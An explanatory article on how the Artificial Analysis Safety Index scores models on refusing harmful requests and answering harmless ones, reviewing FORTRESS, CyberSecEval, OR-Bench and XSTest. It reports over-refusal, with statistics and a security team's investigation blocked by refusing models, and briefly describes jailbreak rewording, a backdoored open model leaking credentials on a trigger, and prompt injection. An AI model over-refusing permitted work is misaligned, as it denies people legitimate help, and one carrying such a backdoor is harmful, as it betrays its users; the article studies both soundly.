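# The Artificial Analysis Safety Index: how it measures refusal of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones

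## What the Safety Index is and the problem it measures

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index is a score for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents. It combines how often a model refuses requests for harmful help with how often it answers harmless requests about the same dangerous subjects. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes comparisons, launched the index on 1 December 2026. The launch chart used results from 56 models, and a public leaderboard shows results for newer ones.

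Artificial Analysis wants the score to help users and decision-makers choose a model that suits their purpose, according to its launch article, *Toward a safer future* (2026). For example, a bank choosing a model for its customer help desk might consult it. Besides price and speed, the bank will want some idea of how the model responds when a customer types something dangerous, and how often it refuses ordinary questions from worried customers.

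The score combines the results of five tests. Four are Artificial Analysis's own versions of public evaluations: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The company wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether a model still refuses when users try common tricks to get around its refusal. The harmful requests are for things that almost everyone condemns, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. The choice of harms is based on a list of risks that the company drew up with NVIDIA, Microsoft and other firms.

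Artificial Analysis introduces the index by pointing to recent incidents in which, it says, models pursued their goals with great persistence and did harm along the way. The index tests for a slightly different problem, misuse, by measuring what a model does when a person asks for something harmful. It does not test for the behavior in those incidents. The company calls the index a first step.

### The company and its income

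Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron founded Artificial Analysis, which is based in San Francisco. The company has tested more than 500 models, according to its *The benchmark of AI*. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Artificial Analysis* (2026), Hill-Smith said that in 2023 he was building a research assistant for lawyers and needed to know the smallest model that could manage each step, but found nobody who measured such things independently across all the models. He and Cameron put their own comparisons online in January 2024 as a side project. Two years later, the company had just over 20 people.

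Developers also publish test results, but each sets up the tests in its own way. Hill-Smith cited Google, which gave its Gemini 1.0 Ultra model 32 worked examples in every topic to beat GPT-4's score on MMLU, a well-known test of knowledge. Artificial Analysis runs every model under the same conditions, which is a large part of its value.

Artificial Analysis' website is free. The company earns its money from subscriptions, which start at $417 a month per seat, and from private testing. It offers model developers private testing and launch support too, so a company whose model appears in the rankings may also be a customer. Artificial Analysis states in *Access the world's leading insights on AI* that providers cannot pay for results, changes of method or a listing. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that the company also registers accounts that do not carry its name and reruns the tests through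 them, because a developer could give it private access to a different model from the one the public gets.

These precautions deal with bought and doctored scores, but they can do little about a subtler effect that Hill-Smith raised. Once everybody watches a score, developers work to raise it, and it can go up without the general improvement it should track.

Most of the company's other indexes measure ability. The main one is the Intelligence Index, which *Intelligence Benchmarking* by Artificial Analysis describes as nine evaluations in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science, and a general group for knowledge and reasoning. Since version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October, 60% of that index has relied on questions or answers that the public cannot see. The Safety Index is weaker in this respect, since four of its five parts derive from public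 evaluations that any developer can study. Other indexes cover coding agents, search tools, cyber defence, progress over time, the openness of models, and work in professions such as law and medicine. The launch article plots the Safety Index against the Intelligence Index, so readers can check whether more capable models also score better on safety.

### Two opposite errors

Suppose one person asks a model how customers can recognise a fake message from their bank, and another asks it to write a fake bank message to send to the bank's customers. The two requests share most of their words. The model should answer the first and refuse the second. It can fail by writing the fake message or by refusing to help the person who wants to avoid being fooled. The second failure, usually called over-refusal, tends to happen when a harmless request looks like a harmful one.

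Researchers built tests around harmless requests that look harmful well before the Safety Index. XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, includes both harmless requests that sound dangerous and requests that really are unsafe, so it can detect both over-refusal and harmful compliance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page has results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the test to separate them, so newer tests need harder pairs. Scale Labs, which made the original FORTRESS evaluation, also objects that many researchers test the two errors separately, with one benchmark for over-refusal and another for attacks. FORTRESS pairs every malicious prompt with a harmless one.

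The Safety Index uses one rate for each kind of request. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and the compliance rate is the share of harmless requests that it answers. Higher is better for both. Four imaginary models show why neither rate means much alone:

| Imaginary model | Refusal rate | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% |
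| Refuses half of all requests at random | 50% | 50% |
| Looks at what the request is for | 90% | 85% |

Ranking these models by refusal rate would put the first on top, although a program that refuses every request would score just as high. Ranking them by compliance rate would put the second on top, although it also complies with every harmful request. For each of the first three models, the two rates add up to 100%. This is true of any model whose refusals don't depend on whether a request is harmful. If it refuses a share *p* of both harmful and harmless requests, its refusal rate is *p* and its compliance rate is 1 − *p*, so it can raise one only by lowering the other by the same amount. The fourth model's rates add up to 175%, and the 75 points above 100 reflect its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

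Artificial Analysis also cites the model that refuses everything as its reason for combining the two rates. It combines them using a refusal-weighted mean, which gives the refusal rate more weight because the harms are so grave.

Over-refusal causes harm, including harm to safety. The clearest case is computer security, where defenders and attackers both need to find the weak points in a program. Blocking a defender's work leaves those weak points unrepaired. The Cyber Index from Artificial Analysis (2026) asks models to look for vulnerabilities in real software and repair them, and never asks for a working attack, yet the company's chart of the results has a category for safety blocks alongside the one for successes.

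The harmless requests in the Safety Index concern the same types of harm as the harmful ones, which makes the two hard to tell apart. A compliance rate of 80% would therefore not mean that a model refuses a fifth of everyday tasks, such as summarising a contract or planning a holiday.

### From request to verdict

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, lists several ways developers can prevent harmful answers to harmful requests: refusal training, filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers.

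Refusal training is part of safety training, which changes the model itself. The developer trains the model on many requests and rewards it for declining the harmful ones, until it also declines similar requests that were not in its training data. A safety classifier is a separate filter, often a smaller model. It checks the request before the main model handles it, or the answer before the user gets it, and blocks what it rates as dangerous. The user may therefore see a refusal even when the main model would have answered.

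Whether a classifier filters a user's exchanges with a model depends on how the user reaches the model. Many developers keep their models on their own computers and sell access through a first-party endpoint, a paid interface to which customers' software sends requests. That access includes any filters the developer runs there. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers set during training. People who run such a model on their own machines get its safety training with the download but can leave out all the filters. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* labels open-weight models whose licences limit or forbid commercial use, but a licence is unlikely to stop somebody who wants help with a crime.

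For the Safety Index, Artificial Analysis tries to imitate what a motivated person could do. It tests proprietary models through first-party endpoints and runs open-weight models locally with no safety classifier, so a proprietary model's score may partly reflect its filters, while an open-weight model's score reflects only its training. The scores fairly show what a determined user can get from each model, but they don't reliably show which developer did better safety training.

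Determined users also reword or reframe harmful requests so that a model is less likely to refuse them. These methods are called adversarial techniques, or more commonly "jailbreaks". A simple one would be to ask for the fake bank message as a prop for a crime novel. A model can refuse nearly all blunt requests and still answer many of the same requests when they are disguised, so a test that used only plain wording would overstate how reliably the model refuses.

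Someone then has to decide whether each answer was a refusal. Reading them all by hand would take far too long, and searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that" misclassifies answers in which the model apologises and then helps. Scale Labs calls such keyword checks brittle. For FORTRESS, it uses a panel of language models as AI judges, which mark each answer against criteria written for that prompt. AI judges also make mistakes. If one mistakes a vague, useless answer for harmful help, the model's refusal rate falls even though the model did no harm.

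### The other safety index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes a separate *AI Safety Index* twice a year, which grades companies rather than models. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts read evidence on nine developers under 37 headings. These include each company's tests for dangerous capabilities, its protection of whistleblowers, its reporting of serious incidents and its plans for keeping control of far more advanced systems. The experts gave grades from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged them. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

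Model behaviour is a small part of these grades. Four of the 37 indicators are benchmark results, including HELM Safety, the Stanford leaderboard from which the AIMS Lab took its XSTest answers. The other 33 cover the company's conduct. The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba Cloud with stronger benchmark performance than expected, but the company got a D- overall and had published no safety framework. Someone choosing between two models for a help desk would learn little from that D- about which requests Alibaba's model refuses. The Safety Index measures this, but not whether the company behind a model has a plan for responding to alarming test results.

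## Which harms it covers and who chose them

Artificial Analysis launched the Safety Index together with the Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy, a classification of the risks that companies take on when they use language models. The taxonomy has five areas. Artificial Analysis gives examples from each and marks most of them for a future version of the index:

| Area | In the index now | Marked for later |
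|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Offensive cyber | Malicious tool calls; safety policy extraction |
| Data protection | None | Disclosure of personal information; disclosure of training data; model theft |
| Content | Self-harm; child safety; CBRNE | Non-consensual sexual imagery |
| Human-AI interaction | None | Deception; dark patterns; sycophancy |
| Bias | None | AI profiling; marginalisation |

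CBRNE stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A tool call is a model's instruction to another program, for instance to send an email or delete a file. Safety policy extraction presumably means getting a model to reveal the rules behind its refusals. Dark patterns are designs that steer people into choices they didn't mean to make. A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear.

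The index covers four of these 15 examples, and nothing from three of the five areas. Stanford's safety leaderboard, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), started with a wider range of harms. It combined five benchmarks across six categories of risk, including discrimination and deception, which Artificial Analysis has postponed covering.

### The reason for starting here

Artificial Analysis says it began with "near universally condemned harms with no legitimate use", which its industry partners had named as their greatest concern. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. It plans to add these areas later.

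This is a sensible way to begin, because a refusal rate requires an agreed right answer for every request. If reasonable people disagree about whether a model should help, a test that counts helping as a failure mostly measures whether the developer agrees with the test's author.

That reason doesn't explain the whole list, though. Hardly anyone defends sexual images made without the subject's consent or considers malicious tool calls a matter of taste, yet both are marked for later. The reason may be practical rather than moral, since both may be harder to test. Testing for the images could require a model that makes them, and testing for the tool calls could require a model with working tools.

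Part of the bias area also looks ready for testing. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes a test of AI profiling, in which a model sorts people by traits it has guessed. The company wrote 260 profiling requests and paired each with a similar lawful one, a format the Safety Index already uses. Ranking job candidates by interview score is ordinary work, for example, but also flagging those who are probably foreign-born is profiling. Cases like this one require little judgement, even if others in the bias area require a lot.

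### Offensive cyber and self-harm

Child safety and CBRNE fit the company's reason well. In Scale AI's example, an analyst at a defence agency asks a model to summarise public reports on a chemical plant accident, then asks how to cause one, supposedly for a training exercise. The model should answer the first request and refuse the second, whoever the analyst is.

With hacking, it matters a great deal who is asking. Cisco, one of the partners, sells a product called AI Defense that attacks customers' AI systems to find their weak points, which is known as red teaming. *Cisco Puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming* (Narcisi, 2026) reports that the product now uses one of Anthropic's strongest models to imitate how an attacker thinks. Cisco allows attacks only on authorised targets, ties each exercise to a named operator and keeps a full record. The technical work closely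 resembles a criminal's, but the owner's permission makes it legitimate. A model that has only the text of a request can't check for permission, and anyone can claim to have it.

On 2 December, the day after the Safety Index came out, Cisco released *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026), a benchmark for security agents. It tests exploitation (using a weak point to break in) alongside analysis, defence and repair. Cisco, one of the firms behind the taxonomy, therefore treats exploitation as a skill worth measuring, while the taxonomy lists offensive cyber as a risk. The two positions are compatible, but treating exploitation as a skill worth measuring is hard to reconcile with the phrase "no legitimate use".

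Even purely defensive security work can require some of the same steps as an attack. In one of the three tests in its Cyber Index, Artificial Analysis has models reproduce the memory errors they find before repairing them, and an attacker would also have to trigger those errors.

Refusing cybersecurity requests can hinder people investigating an attack. *Are Open-Weight AI Models a Cybersecurity Threat?*, an article from the software vendor AvePoint, describes a team investigating about 17,000 attack events. The models it tried first refused to process the attackers' code and commands, although the investigation was clearly harmless. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, which processed the material on the team's own machines.

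"No legitimate use" accurately describes some offensive cyber requests, such as one for ransomware to use against a hospital, but not the whole category. The prompts in the index's component tests determine whether it covers only such clear cases.

When a request involves self-harm, the person asking is often the person in danger and needs more than a refusal. Suppose somebody in despair asks about ways to die. One model replies only that it can't help with that. Another also withholds the information, but asks whether the person is safe and suggests a crisis line. The refusal rate doesn't capture the difference between these answers, even though the first may leave the person feeling turned away.

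Scale AI has released DistressBench, a test it wrote with clinicians to measure how well models respond to users in crisis, according to the company's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026). It is not one of the index's five tests. A company choosing a model for a health app would need a test like this, because a high refusal rate on self-harm shows only that the model withholds dangerous information.

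### The paper behind the taxonomy

The five areas predate the index. On 16 October 2026, Microsoft announced a paper it wrote with the chip maker NVIDIA, *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*. In *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, Scovetta (2026) presented the paper as guidance for companies, with a shared taxonomy, evaluations and controls. In *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Markovic (2026) lists the same five categories that Artificial Analysis uses, divided into 30 more specific types of risk. Artificial Analysis describes the taxonomy as a joint effort with NVIDIA and Microsoft, but it is unclear what Artificial Analysis added to the October version.

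The paper is about who must supply the safeguards when a company runs an open-weight model without the developer's filters. Anyone who holds the model's files can also weaken or remove its safety training. The provider's safeguards, in the paper's words, "are no longer universally enforceable". As Markovic explains, the paper holds that risk depends on the model, its use and the protection around it. It does not conclude that open models are riskier in themselves.

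The taxonomy was written for businesses, which explains why it contains risks that have little to do with weapons or abuse. One of them, according to Scale AI, is excessive token generation. Attackers hide instructions in an email or a support ticket, and the model that reads it produces masses of useless text, which harms only the business paying for it. Artificial Analysis started with the risks in the taxonomy that matter most to the general public.

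The paper also gives advice that implies a limit to any test of behaviour, including the Safety Index. NVIDIA and Microsoft tell companies to "establish provenance before behavior", meaning they should confirm where a model came from before they test what it does, because someone may have altered a downloaded copy on its way to the user. A cryptographic signature lets the user check that the file matches the original, and the paper advises companies to record an unsigned model as an open risk.

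Markovic describes how researchers at ProjectDiscovery, a security company, used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in a small open model. When the trigger appeared during a coding task, the model disclosed the project's credentials. A model like this could refuse every harmful request in the Safety Index, since none of them would contain the trigger. A published score applies to the copy that Artificial Analysis tested, so a buyer has to check that theirs is the same.

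NVIDIA has also turned the taxonomy into a set of tools called Model Risk Bench. Scale AI says it was released with the paper in October, but NVIDIA announced it as new on 1 December, the day the Safety Index launched. NVIDIA's announcement is better evidence for the formal launch date, though some of the material may have been online since the paper came out.

IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, describes a package of common risk definitions, evaluation methods and extra training to correct weaknesses found in the evaluations. A company can measure a model, train it further, measure it again and then deploy it with NVIDIA's software. Cisco contributed models and tools for tasks such as checking code and protecting personal data. Goodfire, another partner, is working with NVIDIA on monitors that check a model's internal activity for signs of harmful intent,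 which would allow a more precise response than refusal.

The index and Model Risk Bench use the same taxonomy for different purposes. Artificial Analysis ranks models for buyers, while NVIDIA helps companies adapt and deploy them.

### The partners and their interests

Artificial Analysis names NVIDIA, Microsoft and 24 supporting organisations as partners in the taxonomy. Grouped by their main business, they are:

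| Main role | Partners |
|---|---|
| Develop models | NVIDIA, Microsoft, AI21, Inflection, NAVER, Nous Research, Prime Intellect, Reflection |
| Sell security or safety products | Alice, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Goodfire, Gray Swan, HiddenLayer, Hirundo, Straiker |
| Supply data, tests or training for models | AfterQuery, Applied Compute, Fleet AI, Handshake, Mercor, Scale |
| Other | Cohesity and NetApp (data storage and protection), Hugging Face (hosting of open models), MITRE (non-profit research) |

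Several partners belong in more than one row; Microsoft also sells security software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the strongest models, are absent. Child-protection charities and medical bodies are also absent, although two of the four harms in the index are child safety and self-harm. The harms that Artificial Analysis says its partners identified as most concerning therefore reflect the concerns of one part of the technology industry.

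Partners that develop models want their own models to score well, while partners that sell filters and monitoring have more to offer if models score badly, particularly models without filters. This conflict provides some protection against a test that favors either group.

NVIDIA has the most at stake. It develops the Nemotron family of open models and announced the next generation on the day the index launched. In July it opposed blanket bans on open-weight models, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). In September it released software to prevent AI security incidents, according to ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026). It would benefit if companies saw open models as a risk they can manage with the right tools. The British government's AI Security Institute takes a similar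 view, though it has nothing to sell. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* credits open models with greater transparency and less market concentration, while warning of risks that closed models don't have.

The index leaves profiling for later, which spared NVIDIA an awkward result. Before extra training, its Nemotron 3.5 Bolt declined only 8% of the requests in Scale's profiling test. Other developers' models may be no better, and nothing suggests that this result affected the choice of harms. The index's test conditions don't favour NVIDIA, because Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models without the filters that protect closed ones.

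Scale's position is more delicate because it created FORTRESS, which Artificial Analysis adapted for one of the five component tests, and has also trained NVIDIA's models to do better on FORTRESS. Artificial Analysis has used a partner's test before. Its Decision Index, which ranks models built to make quick choices for other software, includes a test from NVIDIA, and NVIDIA now has its own decision model.

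There are still good reasons to involve these companies. They see where models fail in use, and Scale built tests for some of the taxonomy's risks because no public test existed. Their support could also help one test become a common standard. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which developers of leading models had used by March 2024. Developers are more likely to use a list that 26 organisations have backed than another academic benchmark.

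When industry helps choose the subjects of a test, the usual safeguard is to keep the questions secret. MLCommons, an industry-backed consortium, did this with its AILuminate safety benchmark. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), none of the tested models had access to the prompts in advance or to the model that judged the answers. For its Cyber Index, Artificial Analysis has private tests from two partners, Collinear AI and Vercel.

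The Safety Index, which relies mostly on public tests, has less protection of this kind. The company's general rule against paid results also applies to the index, but its introduction of the partners includes no separate rule for partners whose own models are ranked. Partners could hardly change a model's score directly, but they have had a say in which harms the index covers, and some know parts of the test unusually well.

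## The four public evaluations in the index

Artificial Analysis adapted four of the index's five tests from public evaluations and added "-AA" to their names. In its Decision Index, it also uses the ending for EvalSafe-O*NET-AA, which it describes as based on another company's benchmark, but leaves the name of NVIDIA's When2Call unchanged. The ending therefore seems to mark a changed test, and a model's result on FORTRESS-AA may differ from its result on FORTRESS.

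It is unclear which prompts Artificial Analysis kept from the four safety tests, whether it reworded them, how it matched harmful requests with harmless ones, and which AI model judges the answers. Three of the original tests have well-known designs, though, and count failures in quite different ways.

### FORTRESS

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) introduced Scale AI's test of whether models help with threats to national security and public safety. Experts wrote 500 dangerous prompts in three areas: CBRNE weapons, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial wrongdoing. Scale AI says the prompts are grounded in American and international law, which is a firmer basis for calling them dangerous than the writers' own opinion. Many of the prompts disguise what the user wants, so FORTRESS already tests some of what AA-Safety-Adversarial was written to test.

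Each dangerous prompt has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions. For a request about laundering money, one question might be whether the response explains how to hide who owns a company, and another whether it explains how to avoid a bank's checks. A panel of AI judges answers the questions, and the more often they answer yes, the higher the response's risk score. The average over all 500 prompts is the model's adversarial risk score, on a scale from 0 to 100.

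Judging whether an answer is harmful requires knowing which details matter to a bomb-maker or a fraudster. The lists contain the experts' knowledge of this, so the judge only has to check whether an answer includes particular details.

The over-refusal score is simpler. Each dangerous prompt has a harmless look-alike, and the score is the percentage of these that the model refuses. Lower is better for both scores. Scale Labs' *FORTRESS* gives these results from the original study:

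| Model | Adversarial risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least dangerous help but refused 109 of the 500 harmless prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only seven, but its risk score was more than four times as high as Claude's. DeepSeek-R1 clearly refused almost no harmless prompts, though its reported rate of 0.06 percent looks like an error, since one refusal in 500 would be 0.2 percent.

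The four models rank in exactly opposite orders on the two scores, but the trade-off between the scores is very uneven. Compared with Claude, o1 had 7.6 points more risk and 16.6 points less over-refusal. Compared with o1, Gemini had 44.6 points more risk and only 3.8 points less over-refusal. Caution added much less over-refusal in o1 than in Claude, so o1 was probably better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, and not only less cautious.

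These models are now old. More recent results come from Scale AI's work on Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, one of NVIDIA's open models. Before any extra safety training, its risk score was 56.4 when it answered immediately and 25.8 when it reasoned first. That 30.6-point difference is larger than the gap between many models, so anyone publishing a ranking that includes FORTRESS has to specify whether the models reasoned before answering.

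Extra training lowered Lightning's risk score with reasoning to 15.3, which Scale AI describes as ahead of many leading models on its public leaderboard. The first stage cut the score to 20.8 without adding refusals. The later stages cut it by another 5.5 points, but over-refusal, the share of harmless requests the model refuses, rose from 8.0% to 12.5%.

Artificial Analysis can't directly convert a FORTRESS risk score into a refusal rate. Suppose one model fully helps with 20% of the dangerous prompts, another gives half-useful help with 40%, and both refuse the rest. Both have a risk score of 20, but the first has a refusal rate of 80% and the second 60%. A model might also neither refuse nor help, for instance by replying to a request for a weapon with a few remarks on the weapon's history. FORTRESS would give that reply a low risk score, but an index that counts refusals needs a rule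 for how to classify it.

Scale AI's leaderboard also uses some private prompts, a protection that FORTRESS-AA would lose if it relied on the public ones alone.

### CyberSecEval

Meta, the developer of the Llama models, released CyberSecEval in December 2023 and has extended it several times since. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt et al., 2023) measured how often models write insecure code for programmers who want ordinary code. It also tested refusal, by measuring how often models comply with requests for help with a cyberattack.

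Meta's researchers based the attack requests on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers use. MITRE, one of the partners in the risk taxonomy, maintains it. The researchers wrote 1,000 prompts across ten of the catalogue's categories.

One language model works out what an answer would let an attacker do, and a second decides whether that counts as help. When Bhatt and colleagues checked this grading method against human judgement, 94% of the answers it marked as harmful were harmful, and it caught 84% of all harmful answers. The harmful answers it missed make models look somewhat safer than they are.

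The second version, *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt and colleagues, 2024), added a false refusal rate, which measures how often a model refuses harmless security questions, such as how defenders recognise a particular method. A false refusal rate of 10% is a compliance rate of 90%.

Many models did fairly well at answering borderline questions while still refusing most requests for attacks. On average, models helped with 28% of requests for attacks, down from 52% in the first study. The two studies tested different groups of models, so the drop shows a change in what developers were releasing rather than an improvement in any one model.

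Later versions moved further from measuring refusal. In *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), Wan and colleagues examined what models could do for an attacker, including deceiving people into giving up information and carrying out attacks without human help. In 2025, Meta added tests of defensive work, including one developed with CrowdStrike, another partner in the taxonomy.

CyberSecEval now covers so many different measurements that it is hard to tell from the name what CyberSecEval-AA contains. CyberSecEval-AA most likely combines the attack requests from the first version with the harmless requests from the second, because together they supply the two rates that the index needs. Other parts of CyberSecEval fit the index badly. A model that writes insecure code has made a mistake in answering a legitimate request, and refusing would be no better. Prompt-injection tests check whether a model obeys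 instructions hidden in a document, and the right response is usually to ignore those instructions and finish the task.

### XSTest, the hand-written forerunner

OR-Bench, the index's main source of over-refusal tests, grew out of a problem that XSTest had exposed. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) contains 250 handwritten harmless prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The harmless prompts fall into ten types, each aimed at a different way of misreading a request. One type uses words with two meanings, such as "kill" for ending a computer program. Others concern violent events in history or private details about fictional characters.

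The type of prompt helps to explain why a model refused it. When a model refuses a request to "kill" a program, the word itself probably triggered the refusal. A refusal to discuss a historical massacre may instead mean that the model interpreted the words correctly but got the purpose of the request wrong.

The released results include 2,250 answers from five set-ups of models from Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, two people and GPT-4 graded the answers, with a separate grade for partial refusals. Llama 2 with its standard system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's message) did worst, fully refusing 38% of the harmless prompts. Without the system prompt, it fully refused about 14%.

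Much of the model's apparent character therefore came from a few lines of system prompt that a customer could delete, which affects comparisons between tests. Kaiyom and colleagues made XSTest one of the five parts of HELM Safety. That leaderboard runs it without a system prompt, so its results are narrower in scope than those of the original study.

Hand-writing kept XSTest small. A harder test needed many more prompts, and somebody had to find the ones that still cause trouble.

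### OR-Bench

In *OR-Bench*, Cui and colleagues (2024) automated the writing. They started with harmful requests, called seeds, that a language model had produced. A model then rewrote each seed into several requests that kept the sensitive subject but had a harmless purpose. A seed asking how to commit a fraud might become a question about how a company can detect it. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten request was harmless, and the researchers kept those that passed.

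The process produced about 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories, including self-harm, violence, privacy, deception and hate. The evaluation also has a hard subset of about 1,000 of these prompts, which several of the leading models of the time had refused, and a separate set of about 600 toxic prompts that a model should refuse.

A person checked that each XSTest prompt was harmless, but OR-Bench used models for this check, so a few requests that are still dangerous probably got through. A model that correctly refuses one of these loses a point. This problem is most likely in the hard set, which contains only prompts that several models had refused, because some of those refusals may have been correct.

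The hard set also depends on when the researchers put it together, because it contains prompts that 2024 models handled poorly. Newer models may handle many of those prompts well and fail on others outside the set.

The main result was that, across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. (A correlation of 1 would mean that both refusal rates put the models in the same order.) The Claude models of the period were among the safest and also among the most prone to over-refusal. FORTRESS found the same pattern a year later with different prompts, so it is unlikely to be an accident of either test.

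AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page has results for 26 models on a small sample, with 150 harmless and 150 toxic prompts. A model scores by answering the former and refusing the latter:

| Model | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59% |
| Claude 2.1 | 50% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50% |

With equal numbers of harmless and toxic prompts, a program that refuses everything scores 50%. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B scored no higher. Given what Cui and colleagues found about Claude, excessive refusal probably explains its score, but the combined score isn't enough to confirm this.

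A developer can change a model's refusals a great deal without changing the model's name, and the newest version doesn't always score highest. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 61%, the June 2023 version scored 83%, and the January 2024 version scored 72%.

A program graded this sample by searching for phrases typical of refusals, which is unreliable. Cui and colleagues used an AI judge for the smaller sets and phrase-matching for the full set of 80,000, where an AI judge would have been expensive.

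### Iris Safety

It is unclear who made Iris Safety, what its prompts contain or how it grades answers. The index covers self-harm and child safety, but FORTRESS and CyberSecEval cover neither. OR-Bench includes self-harm and a broad category for sexual content, but most of its prompts are harmless. The harmful requests on these two subjects therefore probably come from Iris Safety, AA-Safety-Adversarial or both.

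Some readers, such as a company that wants a model for teenagers, would care most about these two harms, but the best-documented parts of the index cover weapons and hacking.

### How the choice of prompts changes a score

Artificial Analysis had to choose among the available prompts, if only because OR-Bench has so many. That choice can greatly change a model's score even when the model's behavior stays the same.

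A simple formula shows why. For its analysis of XSTest, Stanford AIMS Lab uses the Rasch model, a standard tool from school testing. It gives every language model an ability θ and every prompt a difficulty *z*, and estimates the chance of a correct response as

p = σ(θ − z), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If a model's ability equals a prompt's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of responding correctly. A model with an ability of 2 has a 50% chance on a prompt of difficulty 2 and an 88% chance on a prompt of difficulty 0. If the prompts are harmless, these would be its compliance rates on tests made up entirely of one kind or the other. A compliance rate measured on OR-Bench's hard set would therefore be much lower than one measured on a random sample of its 80,000 prompts.

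The formula fits XSTest well. The lab fitted it to 80% of the 36,450 responses from 81 models and used it to predict the rest. Given one correct and one incorrect response from the remaining 20%, the formula gave the correct one a higher chance of being correct about 90% of the time. Some of that success probably comes from differences in how hard the prompts are, and less from differences in how good the models are.

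*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, and its method also estimates how sharply each prompt separates better models from worse ones. It aims partly to condense the benchmarks into short tests, including adaptive ones, in which the next prompt depends on the model's earlier responses. Short tests can save money by leaving out prompts that every model handles correctly, since these don't affect the ranking.

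So there are good reasons to run fewer prompts than the originals contain, and a well-chosen selection could rank models just as reliably. A compliance rate of 80% on OR-Bench-AA can be usefully compared with another model's rate on the same prompts, but it is a poor guide to how either model would score on the full OR-Bench.

Subject matter must have affected the selection too. OR-Bench has categories for hate, deception and privacy, which are close to the subjects that Artificial Analysis has postponed, so OR-Bench-AA presumably leaves them out. FORTRESS includes terrorism and financial crime, which are not among the company's examples of harms that the index covers. The company says its list is incomplete, so it may have kept them.

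The tests also differ in how closely they match harmful and harmless requests. FORTRESS pairs each dangerous prompt with a harmless look-alike, so a model that refuses the first and answers the second has told two very similar requests apart. OR-Bench keeps its toxic prompts in a separate set. Artificial Analysis says only that its harmful and harmless requests concern the same type of harm, a looser standard that both tests can meet. A model might do well under it because the harmful requests are blunter than the harmless ones, and one-to-one matching makes that shortcut harder.

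The table describes the original tests, with XSTest for comparison. Dashes mark details that are unclear.

| Original test | Harms | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS | CBRNE, political violence and terrorism, crime | 500 | 500 | Panel of AI judges with questions for each dangerous prompt |
| CyberSecEval (help with attacks) | Cyberattacks | 1,000 | – | Two language models for the harmful prompts |
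| Iris Safety | – | – | – | – |
| OR-Bench | Ten categories, including self-harm and violence | About 600 | About 80,000, of which about 1,000 are hard | AI judge for the small sets, phrase-matching for the full set |
| XSTest (not in the index) | Mixed | 200 | 250 | Two people and GPT-4 |

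## The adversarial test and how strong its attacks are

The index needs AA-Safety-Adversarial, a test Artificial Analysis wrote itself, because the leading models now refuse almost every plainly worded harmful request.

### How plain requests stopped separating models

Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard shows how much less useful plain requests have become for testing models. Kaiyom and colleagues included 100 obviously harmful requests as a rough minimum standard for any model. They added HarmBench as a harder test, meant to measure how well jailbreaks work.

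HarmBench came with its own attacks. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, described 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text alone and 110 with an image, and tried 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. HELM Safety leaves the attacks out. According to AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page in Stanford's database of test results, the leaderboard simply asks models for each of 400 behaviours directly, whereas the original wrapped them in 16 attack methods. (The lab's count differs slightly from the paper's.)

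AIMS marks the HELM version as saturated. One of the 81 models in the database received the same verdict on all 400 requests, so the Rasch formula can't give it a finite ability estimate. Models with nearly perfect records are also hard to rank. If one refuses 396 of 400 requests and another refuses 392, the difference could easily be chance.

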